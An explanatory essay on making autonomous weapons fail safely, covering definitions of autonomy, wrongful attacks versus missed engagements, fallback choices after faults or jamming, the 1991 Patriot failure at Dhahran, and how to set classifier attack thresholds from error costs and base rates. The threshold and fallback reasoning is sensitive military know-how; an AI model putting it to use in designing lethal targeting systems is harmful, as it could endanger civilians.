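# Designing autonomous weapons that fail safely

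## Autonomous weapons and the two ways they can fail

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and destroy radar stations. The simplest kind, the contact mine, was common enough by 1907 for states to agree on rules for its use at sea. The range of targets is now widening because cheap drones and machine learning make it possible to send a weapon to look for vehicles or people in places where civilians may also be.

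An autonomous weapon can fail by attacking something it should have spared, or by holding fire when force was needed and permitted. Most measures that make the first error less likely make the second more likely, so a designer who wants the weapon to fail safely has to decide which error to risk, and when.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon is usually classed as autonomous by what it can do after a person switches it on. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. To engage a target means to use force against it, and an operator is always a person. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the wording has hardly changed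 since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate these weapons, agrees. The definition may still change, because a White House memorandum of mid-2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, starts from the same two functions and explains how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know which object will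 set off a strike, or exactly when and where. Many of the safety problems in this field arise from that uncertainty.

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The US Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on technical sophistication, and that states have not agreed on a definition for their international talks. The ICRC counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, since its sensor may be a pressure plate and its target profile a weight, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

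### Four weapons on one scale

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sorts degrees of autonomy by what a person can still do. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected, even if software guides it there, and the person is "in the loop". A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. When nobody can step in, people are "out of the loop". Usage varies. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, whereas the Pentagon counts every supervised weapon as autonomous. The Pentagon's usage is more informative because a supervised weapon does not wait for anyone's consent.

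A remotely piloted armed drone has little autonomy. Its pilot watches a video feed, picks a target and fires. The aircraft may fly its own route, but autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous under either definition.

One step up is a drone that keeps tracking a target its pilot chose. Just Security's example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can circle before diving onto its target and exploding. Operators flew earlier versions until the final dive, when the guidance system took over and could follow the selected target even if the data link failed. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because a person picked the specific target.

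The Phalanx gun, which defends American warships against missiles, is a supervised autonomous weapon when the crew sets it to automatic. It tracks approaching objects by radar and fires at those whose speed and course match a threat, while sailors watch and can stop it. The value of this supervision is open to doubt. *Warfare* classifies Phalanx as a weapon with the human out of the loop, arguing that people are far less able than the machine to monitor and react.

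The most autonomous weapons are drones that a user sends to an area to find a type of object. Israel's Harpy has searched for and destroyed radar emitters this way since the early 1990s. The user chooses the area and the class of target, and the weapon selects which radar to attack. Just Security also cites the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without contact with an operator.

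Harpy and the Switchblade might look much alike in the air, but they differ in whether a person chose the individual target. In a 2023 directive, the Pentagon tried to define how broadly "individual" can be read. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if the operator selects only a model of tank. Scharre thought this was the most significant clarification in the directive, but it leaves hard cases. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is far from clear that a person selected them.

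A change of orders can make some weapons more autonomous without any change to the hardware, so hardware alone does not determine a weapon's category. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. Some analysts believe that the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked retreating fighters in Libya with no link to an operator, but its manufacturer disputes that it was autonomous.

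According to the ICRC, militaries now mostly limit autonomous weapons other than mines to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always supervise them. American planners expect these limits to loosen. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would start actions while people monitor, and which allows for "completely autonomous systems" in future wars. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

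### Wrongful attacks and missed engagements

A wrongful attack is the use of force against a person or thing that nobody should have attacked, whatever the cause. It might result from a software error, an enemy decoy, an operator's mistake or a bad order. The victims might be civilians, friendly troops or, in a crisis, the forces of a country that was not yet at war.

The Pentagon's term, unintended engagement, is narrower. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, along with unacceptable collateral damage. If a commander with faulty intelligence sends a weapon against a convoy of aid lorries and it destroys only those lorries, the attack is wrongful, but it is not an unintended engagement because the commander intended to hit that convoy.

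A missed engagement is a failure to use force when it was both needed and permitted. The term doesn't cover a weapon that lets a tank pass after the battle has moved elsewhere, when force is no longer needed, or one that spares a tank whose crew is surrendering, when force is not permitted. The directive's glossary has no matching term, but its definition of failure implies the idea. Under that definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets".

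The consequences of a missed engagement depend on the weapon. If the ship's gun doesn't fire, the missile hits and sailors die. If a radar-hunting drone finds no clear match and falls into the sea, its user loses a drone and may have to send aircraft past a working radar. The law also treats missed engagements and wrongful attacks differently, since it forbids certain attacks but rarely requires anyone to carry one out. Critics of these weapons understandably focus on wrongful attacks, but the sailors have reason to worry about both failures.

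A weapon's place on the scale also affects what Scharre calls its damage potential, the harm it could do once it begins to fail and before a person can correct it. Semi-autonomous weapons fail too, but a person has to authorise each engagement and can stop after the first bad one. With nobody in the loop, the weapon could in the worst case keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

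### "Always" and "never"

Nuclear planners have long faced a similar tension, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. In testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) described it as central to nuclear command and control. Deterrence requires that a country can always credibly threaten to strike, even in the worst circumstances, because an adversary who thinks otherwise has a reason to attack first. The weapons must also never go off without direction. As War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains, these two demands tend to conflict. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters stops a rogue crew from launching, but it also stops a loyal crew if the enemy has cut communications with headquarters. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, took up Feaver's phrase and wrote that the military commands "have been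 asked to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

The same two demands apply to an autonomous weapon, which must work whenever its user has authorised force and never otherwise, and so does the trade-off between them. But the two kinds of weapon differ in what authorisation covers. People choose a nuclear weapon's target beforehand, so the "never" half depends largely on whether a genuine order has arrived, which codes and locks can check. A person who authorises a weapon like Harpy authorises attacks on a class of objects within an area, and the weapon still has to identify which objects there belong to that class. It can breach the "never" half by attacking a civilian radar that resembles a military one, even if the order is genuine, the lock is intact and no part is broken.

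The two kinds of weapon also differ in how often they are used. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and planners can treat a single unauthorised detonation as intolerable. An autonomous weapon in regular use might classify thousands of objects. Over that many decisions, a tolerable error rate has to replace "never" as the standard, which the Pentagon acknowledges with its phrase "acceptable levels".

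### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets out what an attacker must spare. Its principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Protection can change within seconds. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. Objects can change status too. A civilian lorry becomes a military objective only while it carries troops or otherwise serves the enemy's operations, whereas a tank is one by its nature.

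Proportionality concerns the civilians near a lawful target. An attacker may attack knowing that some of them will be harmed, provided the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and what counts as excessive changes with events, since destroying a radar is worth more the night before an air raid than the week after. The duty of precautions also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

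These duties fall on people, and in the ICRC's view nobody can delegate them to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon must make the assessment before anyone knows the target, so the ICRC concludes that the user must be sure, when activating it, that every strike it could make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. That is a demanding reading, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law implies. It wants a treaty that would, among other things, ban autonomous weapons whose users cannot sufficiently predict their effects.

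Under either reading, the practical lesson for designers is that a user can know more in advance when there are fewer kinds of object the weapon can encounter. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon whose target profile describes a type of enemy submarine, whereas a weapon that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

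### How a classifier produces a score

An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with its target profile rather than applying these rules as a lawyer would. In older weapons, engineers wrote that profile by hand, for example as a radar frequency or a range of speeds. A newer weapon may instead use a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into categories.

A camera image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using adjustable values called weights, often millions of them, and produces one raw score for each category. Suppose the categories are tank, lorry and bus, and the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1. A standard formula, the softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7,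 and divides each result by their total of 64.7. The final scores are about 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for lorry and 0.04 for bus. A weapon set to attack when the tank score passes 0.8 would attack in this case, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not.

Engineers set the weights through training, without writing down what a tank looks like. They feed in many correctly labeled images, measure how far the score for the correct label falls short of 1, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. They repeat this many times.

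The resulting score is less reliable than its precision suggests. Because the scores must add up to 1, a classifier with only those three categories will divide its score among them even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. A score of 0.84 is a true probability only if about 84 of every 100 objects with that score really are tanks, and engineers have to check this under the conditions where the weapon will operate. Even a perfect tank detector would settle only part of the legal question, because it would not detect whether the tank's crew has surrendered or how many people are sheltering behind it.

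Railway engineers build signals so that a fault stops the train, because a stopped train seldom hurts anyone. Holding fire may often be the equivalent for a drone searching a road for trucks. But when a missile is ten seconds away, a defensive weapon that holds fire has failed to protect the ship, so failing safely cannot always mean holding fire.

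## What a weapon should do when something goes wrong

A fallback is what a system does by default when it detects a fault, loses contact or cannot decide. Designers have to choose it in advance because when a weapon needs it, the operator may be out of reach or have only seconds to act. The choice is harder for weapons than for most machines because a fallback that prevents a weapon from making a wrongful attack may also stop it from attacking a legitimate target.

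### Fail-stop, fail-operational and fail-deadly

A fail-stop system halts when something in it breaks. In a lift, for example, tension in the cable holds the brakes open, so if the cable snaps, the brakes grip the rails. Nothing has to detect the break or send a command. Computer scientists use a stricter definition. In Fred Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action*, a fail-stop processor halts instead of making an error that other processors could see. The others must also be able to detect that it has halted and read part of its memory afterwards. Real machines only approximate this, and *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) aims for processors that behave this way "with high probability".

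A fail-operational system keeps working despite a fault. Some airliner systems run the same calculation on three computers and compare the results. If one result differs, the system uses the result the other two share, and the flight continues. If a second computer then fails, the remaining two results conflict, and the system hands control to the pilots because it cannot tell which is right. A more modest approach is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up some functions to keep the rest. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) recommends graceful degradation for military software, but warns that the developers of civilian technology never had to plan for an enemy.

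A fail-deadly system takes its most drastic action when it loses contact. A civilian example is a program that publishes its owner's private files unless the owner logs in every week. Nuclear deterrence can work the same way. British prime ministers write letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and an enemy considering such an attack cannot rule out that the letters order retaliation. A fail-deadly design may make sense when the aim is to deter someone from causing the failure. But an attack drone that struck the nearest vehicle whenever it lost contact would also be fail-deadly, and it could lose contact just by flying behind a hill.

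Stopping is safe for a lift because the danger comes from the lift's own motion. Once the brakes grip, the passengers can wait for an engineer, and nobody gains from the delay. But stopping a ship's gun leaves the ship exposed to an incoming missile. Some weapons cannot stop where they are. A drone whose motor cuts out, for example, falls to the ground with its warhead. An enemy also benefits when a weapon stops, and so has a reason to cause such faults.

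### Fuzes, torpedoes and mines

Designers of older weapons mostly made them harmless by default. A fuze is the device that sets off a shell or bomb, and its safe-and-arm device keeps a barrier between the small, sensitive detonator and the main charge until the weapon is well clear of its user. American safety standards call for at least two independent safety features that respond to different effects of a real launch, such as the jolt of firing and the spin of a shell in flight. A dropped shell is jolted but doesn't spin, so the barrier stays in place. But a fault in either feature can produce a dud, which fails against the enemy and leaves explosive on the ground for someone to find later.

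In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that curved round and sank her, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. Many later torpedoes carry a device that compares their heading with their launch course and shuts them down if they turn back towards the vessel that fired them. Shutting down rarely loses a useful shot, because a torpedo heading for its own submarine is unlikely to be about to hit an enemy.

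The 1907 rules on naval mines, written before radio control was practical, required an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it. They also banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their targets.

The technical annex of the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps, sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver from a distance. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to other anti-personnel mines outside marked areas. States could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced.

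Suppose the main mechanism only just meets its limit and fails in one mine out of ten. To keep the combined failure rate to one in 1,000, the backup must work in 99 of every 100 mines where the main mechanism fails, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. A batch of bad parts that disabled both mechanisms would be a common-mode failure, one fault that makes many units or safeguards fail together. A good backup avoids this by relying on something that happens anyway, such as a battery running flat. In a mine with an electrical fuze, a dead battery might stop the self-destruct mechanism, but it would also disable the mine.

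The annex sets no limit on mines that stop working too early, so a mine that fails on its first night complies, even if soldiers were relying on the minefield to protect them.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot interceptors were fired at the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the way one Patriot battery's computer handled time.

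When the battery's radar found an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only that patch of sky, known as the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and the battery could fire.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and its computer converted the count into seconds using 24-bit registers. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time fell behind by just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 8 hours the error was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the range gate by about 55 metres. After 100 hours it was 0.34 seconds, which shifted the gate by 687 metres. GAO estimated that the battery would lose a Scud entirely after about 20 hours of continuous running, and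 the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Switching the system off and on again took only 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. But the Army had bought the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where crews would move it every few hours. In the Gulf, batteries stayed put and faced missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had drifted by 20% after 8 hours. Officials assumed other users did not run their batteries that long. They wrote a correction but never worked out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late.

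Fear of stopping the system also made the fault harder to find. American commanders had portable recorders that could have captured the battery's performance, but they didn't use them because they thought a recorder might cause a shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data exposed the drift. Each software update also required one to two hours of downtime. Switching the system off for 90 seconds every few hours would have been far safer than leaving the drift uncorrected, though people expecting missiles were understandably reluctant to do it.

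The battery never entered a fallback because it never detected a fault. In effect, it held fire by default, since it could not confirm an object outside the range gate as a Scud. Such a rule helps prevent wrongful attacks, but here it led to a missed engagement. The battery was also not fail-stop by Schneider's definition, because it kept producing wrong results and nobody could tell. A battery that shut down with an alarm after 20 hours would have been safer, since the crew could have restarted it. Adding two identical computers, as an airliner might, would not have helped if all three had started together, because they would all have had the same wrong time.

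### Five fallbacks in two emergencies

Suppose an attack drone is flying to an area where its operator expects to find enemy vehicles, and it loses its radio link before the operator has picked a target. Or suppose a warship loses one of its two sensors when a missile is less than a minute away. Each weapon could hold fire, return, neutralise itself, refer the decision to a person or continue, with sharply different consequences.

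| Fallback | Drone: missed engagement | Drone: wrongful attack | Ship: missed engagement | Ship: wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The vehicles may leave before the link comes back | None while the drone circles, but its battery will run down | The missile probably hits | None |
| Return | The vehicles survive, but the drone can fly again | Very unlikely, though a live warhead comes home | The missile arrives long before the ship could reach port | None |
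| Neutralise itself | The vehicles survive and the user loses the drone | Unlikely, though wreckage may injure people below | The missile probably hits, and so may the next one | None |
| Ask a person | The attack waits until the link comes back | Low, if the operator can still see the target well | The delay may use up the time left to fire | Lower, if the crew knows something the computer doesn't |
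| Continue | Least likely | Most likely, and nobody can call off the attack | Less likely, though the aim may be worse | A friendly or civilian aircraft may be at risk |

The drone can use several of these in turn. It might circle for a few minutes while it tries to reconnect, then fly home, and neutralise itself only if it can't get there. The user usually loses a mission this way, and occasionally a drone. For the ship, any of the responses in the first three rows would probably let the missile through. Asking the crew helps only if they have time to answer and information of their own, perhaps from a lookout or another ship. Otherwise the best choice is probably to continue in a reduced mode, in which the weapon relies on its remaining sensor and fires only at objects that approach at a missile's speed on a collision course.

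The risk of letting the drone continue after it loses contact depends largely on what "continue" means. If the operator had already picked a vehicle, the drone would only finish the attack on it, as the Switchblade could. The operator could no longer call off the strike if a bus pulled up alongside, but the drone would not be choosing a new target. Searching for a new target after losing contact is much riskier, because no person has checked that target.

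The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. With its link down, the drone can't reach an operator, so it must end the attack. The rule is less restrictive for the ship, whose commander presumably intends the defences to keep firing at a missile for as long as they can. The same question of what to do next arises when a classifier abstains, or declines to decide.

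The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and attack new targets on their own. The 2023 version dropped this requirement. The change may matter less than it seems, because a drone with a mode for choosing its own targets counts as autonomous and would normally need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

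### When an enemy causes the fault

Weapon designers have to assume that someone will deliberately try to cause faults. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* predicts that militaries will jam each other's communications in any conflict. Hall (2017), who wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* while he was an analyst for the US Joint Staff, adds sensor jamming. The Pentagon's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and false signals as well as software errors, so its engineers have to deal with enemy interference too.

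This leads to an argument against restrained fallbacks, meaning those that withhold force:

1. A weapon with a restrained fallback does not attack if it loses its link or cannot interpret its sensor readings.
2. An enemy can cause those conditions deliberately.
3. Causing them costs the enemy less than shooting the weapon down or suffering the attack.
4. The enemy knows the fallback, or can learn it by watching what jammed weapons do.
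5. Enemies will therefore jam or deceive such weapons routinely, and the weapons will fail most often against the best-prepared opponents.

People who accept this argument tend to conclude that weapons should carry on without contact. Hall expected militaries to move towards more autonomy because they would need to fight with poor communications. He also thought that troops would refuse to use a system they did not trust to work when needed. According to NDTV, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 allows complete autonomy for other reasons, which are the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI.

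The second and fourth premises are hard to dispute, but the third is weaker. A jammer has to cover the right area at the right time, it can disrupt its owner's radios, and its transmissions help an opponent locate it. The attacker can also protect the link without changing the fallback. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range. And if a jammed drone returns safely, its user can send it out again the next day, so the jamming has only gained the enemy time.

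Even if all the premises hold, the argument shows only that restraint has drawbacks for attack drones, not that continuing the attack would be better. An enemy can exploit a permissive fallback too, by cutting the link so that nobody can call off the attack and then setting out a decoy. At best the attacker wastes a warhead, and at worst the strike endangers people in a clinic beside the decoy. A software "kill switch" doesn't solve this problem because, as Defense One points out, it works only while the communications link does and the system still responds to commands. Jamming that makes a restrained drone useless would therefore also prevent operators from recalling a permissive one.

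The case against holding fire after a fault is much stronger for the ship. If its defences held fire whenever they lost a sensor, an attacker could jam one radar for half a minute while the missile closed in, and the ship would have no later chance to defend itself.

### Different fallbacks for attack and defence

One reply is to give attack weapons restrained fallbacks but let defensive weapons keep operating. American policy is already more lenient towards some defensive weapons. The Department of Defense does not require senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed ships and occupied bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Defense One reported that at least 30 countries had deployed defences with supervised autonomous modes because of the need for speed. Few civilians are likely to be in the way of these weapons,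 and a crew is on hand to stop them.

The reply works for the drone and the ship, but it works less well for other weapons. The 2023 directive extends the same exemption to supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog. An army could send an armed robot into an enemy-held town, and its gun would count as defensive whenever it fired at equipment that threatened the robot, though the people living there would probably call that an attack. If defensive weapons could also keep operating after a fault, the robot might go on shooting in a crowded street even though its camera was broken.

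A clearly defensive weapon can also be dangerous if it keeps operating after a fault. In 2003 the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, according to Defense One. A Patriot that fired on weaker evidence after a fault might prevent another Dhahran, but it would also be more likely to kill friendly pilots. Hall, who favoured greater use of autonomy, concluded from the record of American defensive systems that they need safeguards against civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces.

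The label can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a drone's target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a city. The drone is an attack weapon, but if it turns back when it loses its link, people may die within minutes.

The choice of fallback should depend on how soon the harm will arrive, whether the user can try again, who else might be in the way and whether a person can still be contacted. Whether the weapon is for attack or defence is only a rough guide to these factors. A warship alone in mid-ocean should probably keep firing after it loses a sensor, but the same ship under a busy airline route has more reason to hold back.

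Commanders could set the fallback for each mission, but crews would then have another setting to get wrong. At Dhahran, soldiers received a vague warning four days before the attack and left the Patriot battery running. A ship's crew could similarly forget to change the mid-ocean setting before entering a busy harbour.

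## Setting the level of certainty required to attack

The weapon's classifier estimates the probability that a target is legitimate, and somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the weapon attacks. This level is the attack threshold. Unlike a fallback, which matters only when something goes wrong, the threshold applies to every object the weapon examines.

### One classifier, many thresholds

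Suppose engineers test a tank detector on equal numbers of tanks and civilian lorries. They try three thresholds and get these results:

| Threshold | Tanks attacked | Lorries attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 spares 19 of every 20 lorries that the weapon would have hit, but increases the share of tanks it misses from 2% to 30%. A lorry under a tarpaulin may score higher than a tank half hidden by trees, so no threshold lets the weapon attack every tank and spare every lorry.

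Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of non-targets the weapon attacks, the vertical axis shows the share of targets it attacks, and each threshold gives one point. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the weapon never attacks, to the top right, where it attacks everything. Random scores would produce a straight diagonal, and a good classifier's curve bends towards the top left corner. Changing the threshold only moves the weapon along its curve, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier, a better sensor or more time to look.

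The curve doesn't show which point to choose, and a designer who doesn't choose one may get the software's default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the default for two categories as 0.5 and warns that this is "most likely not optimal". Using 0.5 for a weapon would mean treating hitting a lorry as no worse than missing a tank.

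### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a legitimate target, *W* the cost of a wrongful attack and *M* the cost of a missed engagement. If the weapon attacks, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Attacking is the better choice only when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

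*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Charles Elkan derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a wrongful attack is 100 times as bad as a missed engagement, setting *W* = 100 and *M* = 1 gives a threshold of 100/101, or about 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so *W* = 1,000 and *M* = 10 would give the same threshold.

For a warship alone in mid-ocean, the harms are nearly the reverse. Firing at a flock of birds wastes ammunition, while ignoring a missile may kill the crew. With *W* = 1 and *M* = 100, the threshold is about 0.01, so the ship should fire even at something that is almost certainly harmless. If the ship is under a busy airline route, the object might be an airliner with 300 people aboard. If a missile would kill 200 sailors and every life counts equally, the threshold rises to 300/500, or 0.6.

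*W* and *M* are differences between outcomes, and planners can easily miscount them. Elkan warns against measuring some costs from one starting point and others from another. A planner who counts a tank's escape as a loss of 1 and its destruction as a gain of 1 makes this mistake and doubles *M*. If *W* is 100, the threshold then drops from about 0.99 to 0.98, and the weapon can attack objects that are about twice as likely to be civilian.

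*M* can also be negative. Suppose destroying a tank is worth 1 but the blast would kill a family next door, a harm of 5. Attacking a real tank is then worse than sparing it, and the weapon should hold fire even if the object is certain to be a tank. A high score therefore can't replace a proportionality assessment.

### When targets are rare

The engineers tested equal numbers of tanks and lorries, but a weapon searching a district will mostly encounter things it must not attack. Suppose it examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, and uses the threshold of 0.9. It detects 95% of the targets and flags 1% of the other 990 objects, so on average it makes 9.5 correct attacks and 9.9 wrongful ones. More than half of its attacks are wrongful, although the detector looked excellent in the test.

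The difference comes from the base rate, the share of targets among all the objects the weapon examines. With *W* = 100 and *M* = 1, the wrongful attacks add a penalty of 990 and the missed targets add 0.5. A weapon that never fired would miss all ten targets, for a penalty of only 10. Raising the threshold to 0.99, as the formula seems to require, is not enough. The weapon would then hit seven targets and make about one wrongful attack, for a total penalty of 102, about ten times the penalty for never firing.

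The formula is correct, but the score is the wrong *p* because it gives the probability that an object is a tank in a population where half the objects are tanks. Elkan shows how to correct it for a new base rate, and the correction is simplest in odds. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a tank. If only one object in 100 is a tank, the odds before the weapon classifies an object are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the object has only a 50% chance of being a tank. For the true probability to reach 0.99, the score would have to be about 0.9999.

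This correction works only if tanks and lorries still look as they did in training and just their proportions have changed. Someone also has to estimate the base rate, which can shift within hours. If a tank column leaves a town as refugees drive in, the same score becomes much weaker evidence that a vehicle is a tank.

Error rates are easy to misread for the same reason. Lavender is an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Articles of War, a West Point blog on the law of war, it reportedly generated at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks after 7 October 2023, with an error rate of 10%. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since officers authorised the strikes, but the arithmetic is the same. If 10% of the people it marked were wrongly marked, that is about 3,700 people. If it had marked 10% of all civilians in a population of about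 two million, that would be close to 200,000 people. A "10% error rate" could describe either, so a commander needs to know which one an engineer means.

### When the weapon can ask a person

Besides attacking or holding fire, the weapon may be able to abstain and pass the case to a person or to the fallback. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters in the 1950s.

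Chow's rule adds a loss from asking, *d*, which covers the delay and the operator's time. Asking is best when both alternatives have an expected loss above *d*. The weapon should therefore attack if *p* is above 1 − *d*/*W*, hold fire if *p* is below *d*/*M*, and ask otherwise. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) generalizes the rule by letting the loss from asking depend on whether the object is really a target. That matters for weapons, because a delay does little harm if the object is a bus and a lot if it is a rocket launcher about to fire.

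With *W* = 100, *M* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the weapon attacks above 0.999 and holds fire below 0.1. If nobody can answer, the single threshold of 0.99 applies again:

| Probability of a legitimate target | Somebody can answer | Nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 0.1 to 0.99 | Ask | Hold fire |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | Ask | Attack |
| Above 0.999 | Attack | Attack |

Losing contact makes the weapon hold fire in most of the cases it would have referred, but when its certainty is between 0.99 and 0.999, it attacks instead. A weapon designed only to minimise expected loss would therefore attack some objects only because its link was down, and an enemy could trigger this by jamming. The designer can avoid this by keeping the 0.999 threshold in all conditions. For an object at 0.995, holding fire has an expected loss of 0.995 and attacking has one of 0.5, so holding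 fire adds about half the loss of a missed engagement. That seems a modest sacrifice for a weapon that doesn't become more willing to attack when it loses contact.

With these values of *W* and *M*, asking is not worthwhile at any level of certainty once *d* passes about 0.99. A ship with ten seconds left may be in that position, because the delay could do as much harm as failing to fire.

The calculation also assumes that the operator always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the operator approves one in 100 of the civilian objects the weapon refers but never rejects a real target. If an object is equally likely to be a target or civilian, asking has an expected loss of 0.6 (0.1 from the delay and 0.5 from the risk of a wrongful approval), compared with 0.5 for holding fire. The weapon should therefore ask the operator only when the probability that the object is a target is above 0.55,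 up from 0.1, and hold fire below that.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a classifier to abstain. An object may be ambiguous, like a vehicle whose outline could be a tank or a lorry, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well because ambiguous objects tend to get middling scores. A novel object, such as a combine harvester, may still get a high score. A weapon therefore needs a separate test for whether an object resembles the training data.

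### Whether the score is a probability

Each of these rules assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores are true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no practical system has.

Engineers check calibration by grouping test objects by score and counting the targets in each group. Suppose that of 1,000 objects scored close to 0.99, only 950 are targets. The true probability is 0.95, so attacking one of these objects has an expected loss of 5, while holding fire has an expected loss of 0.95. The weapon would attack when it should hold fire. The engineers could fix this by replacing scores close to 0.99 with 0.95. If the scores rank objects correctly, the engineers could instead raise the threshold to the score that corresponds to the true probability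 they require, as Elkan suggests for classifiers whose scores are too extreme.

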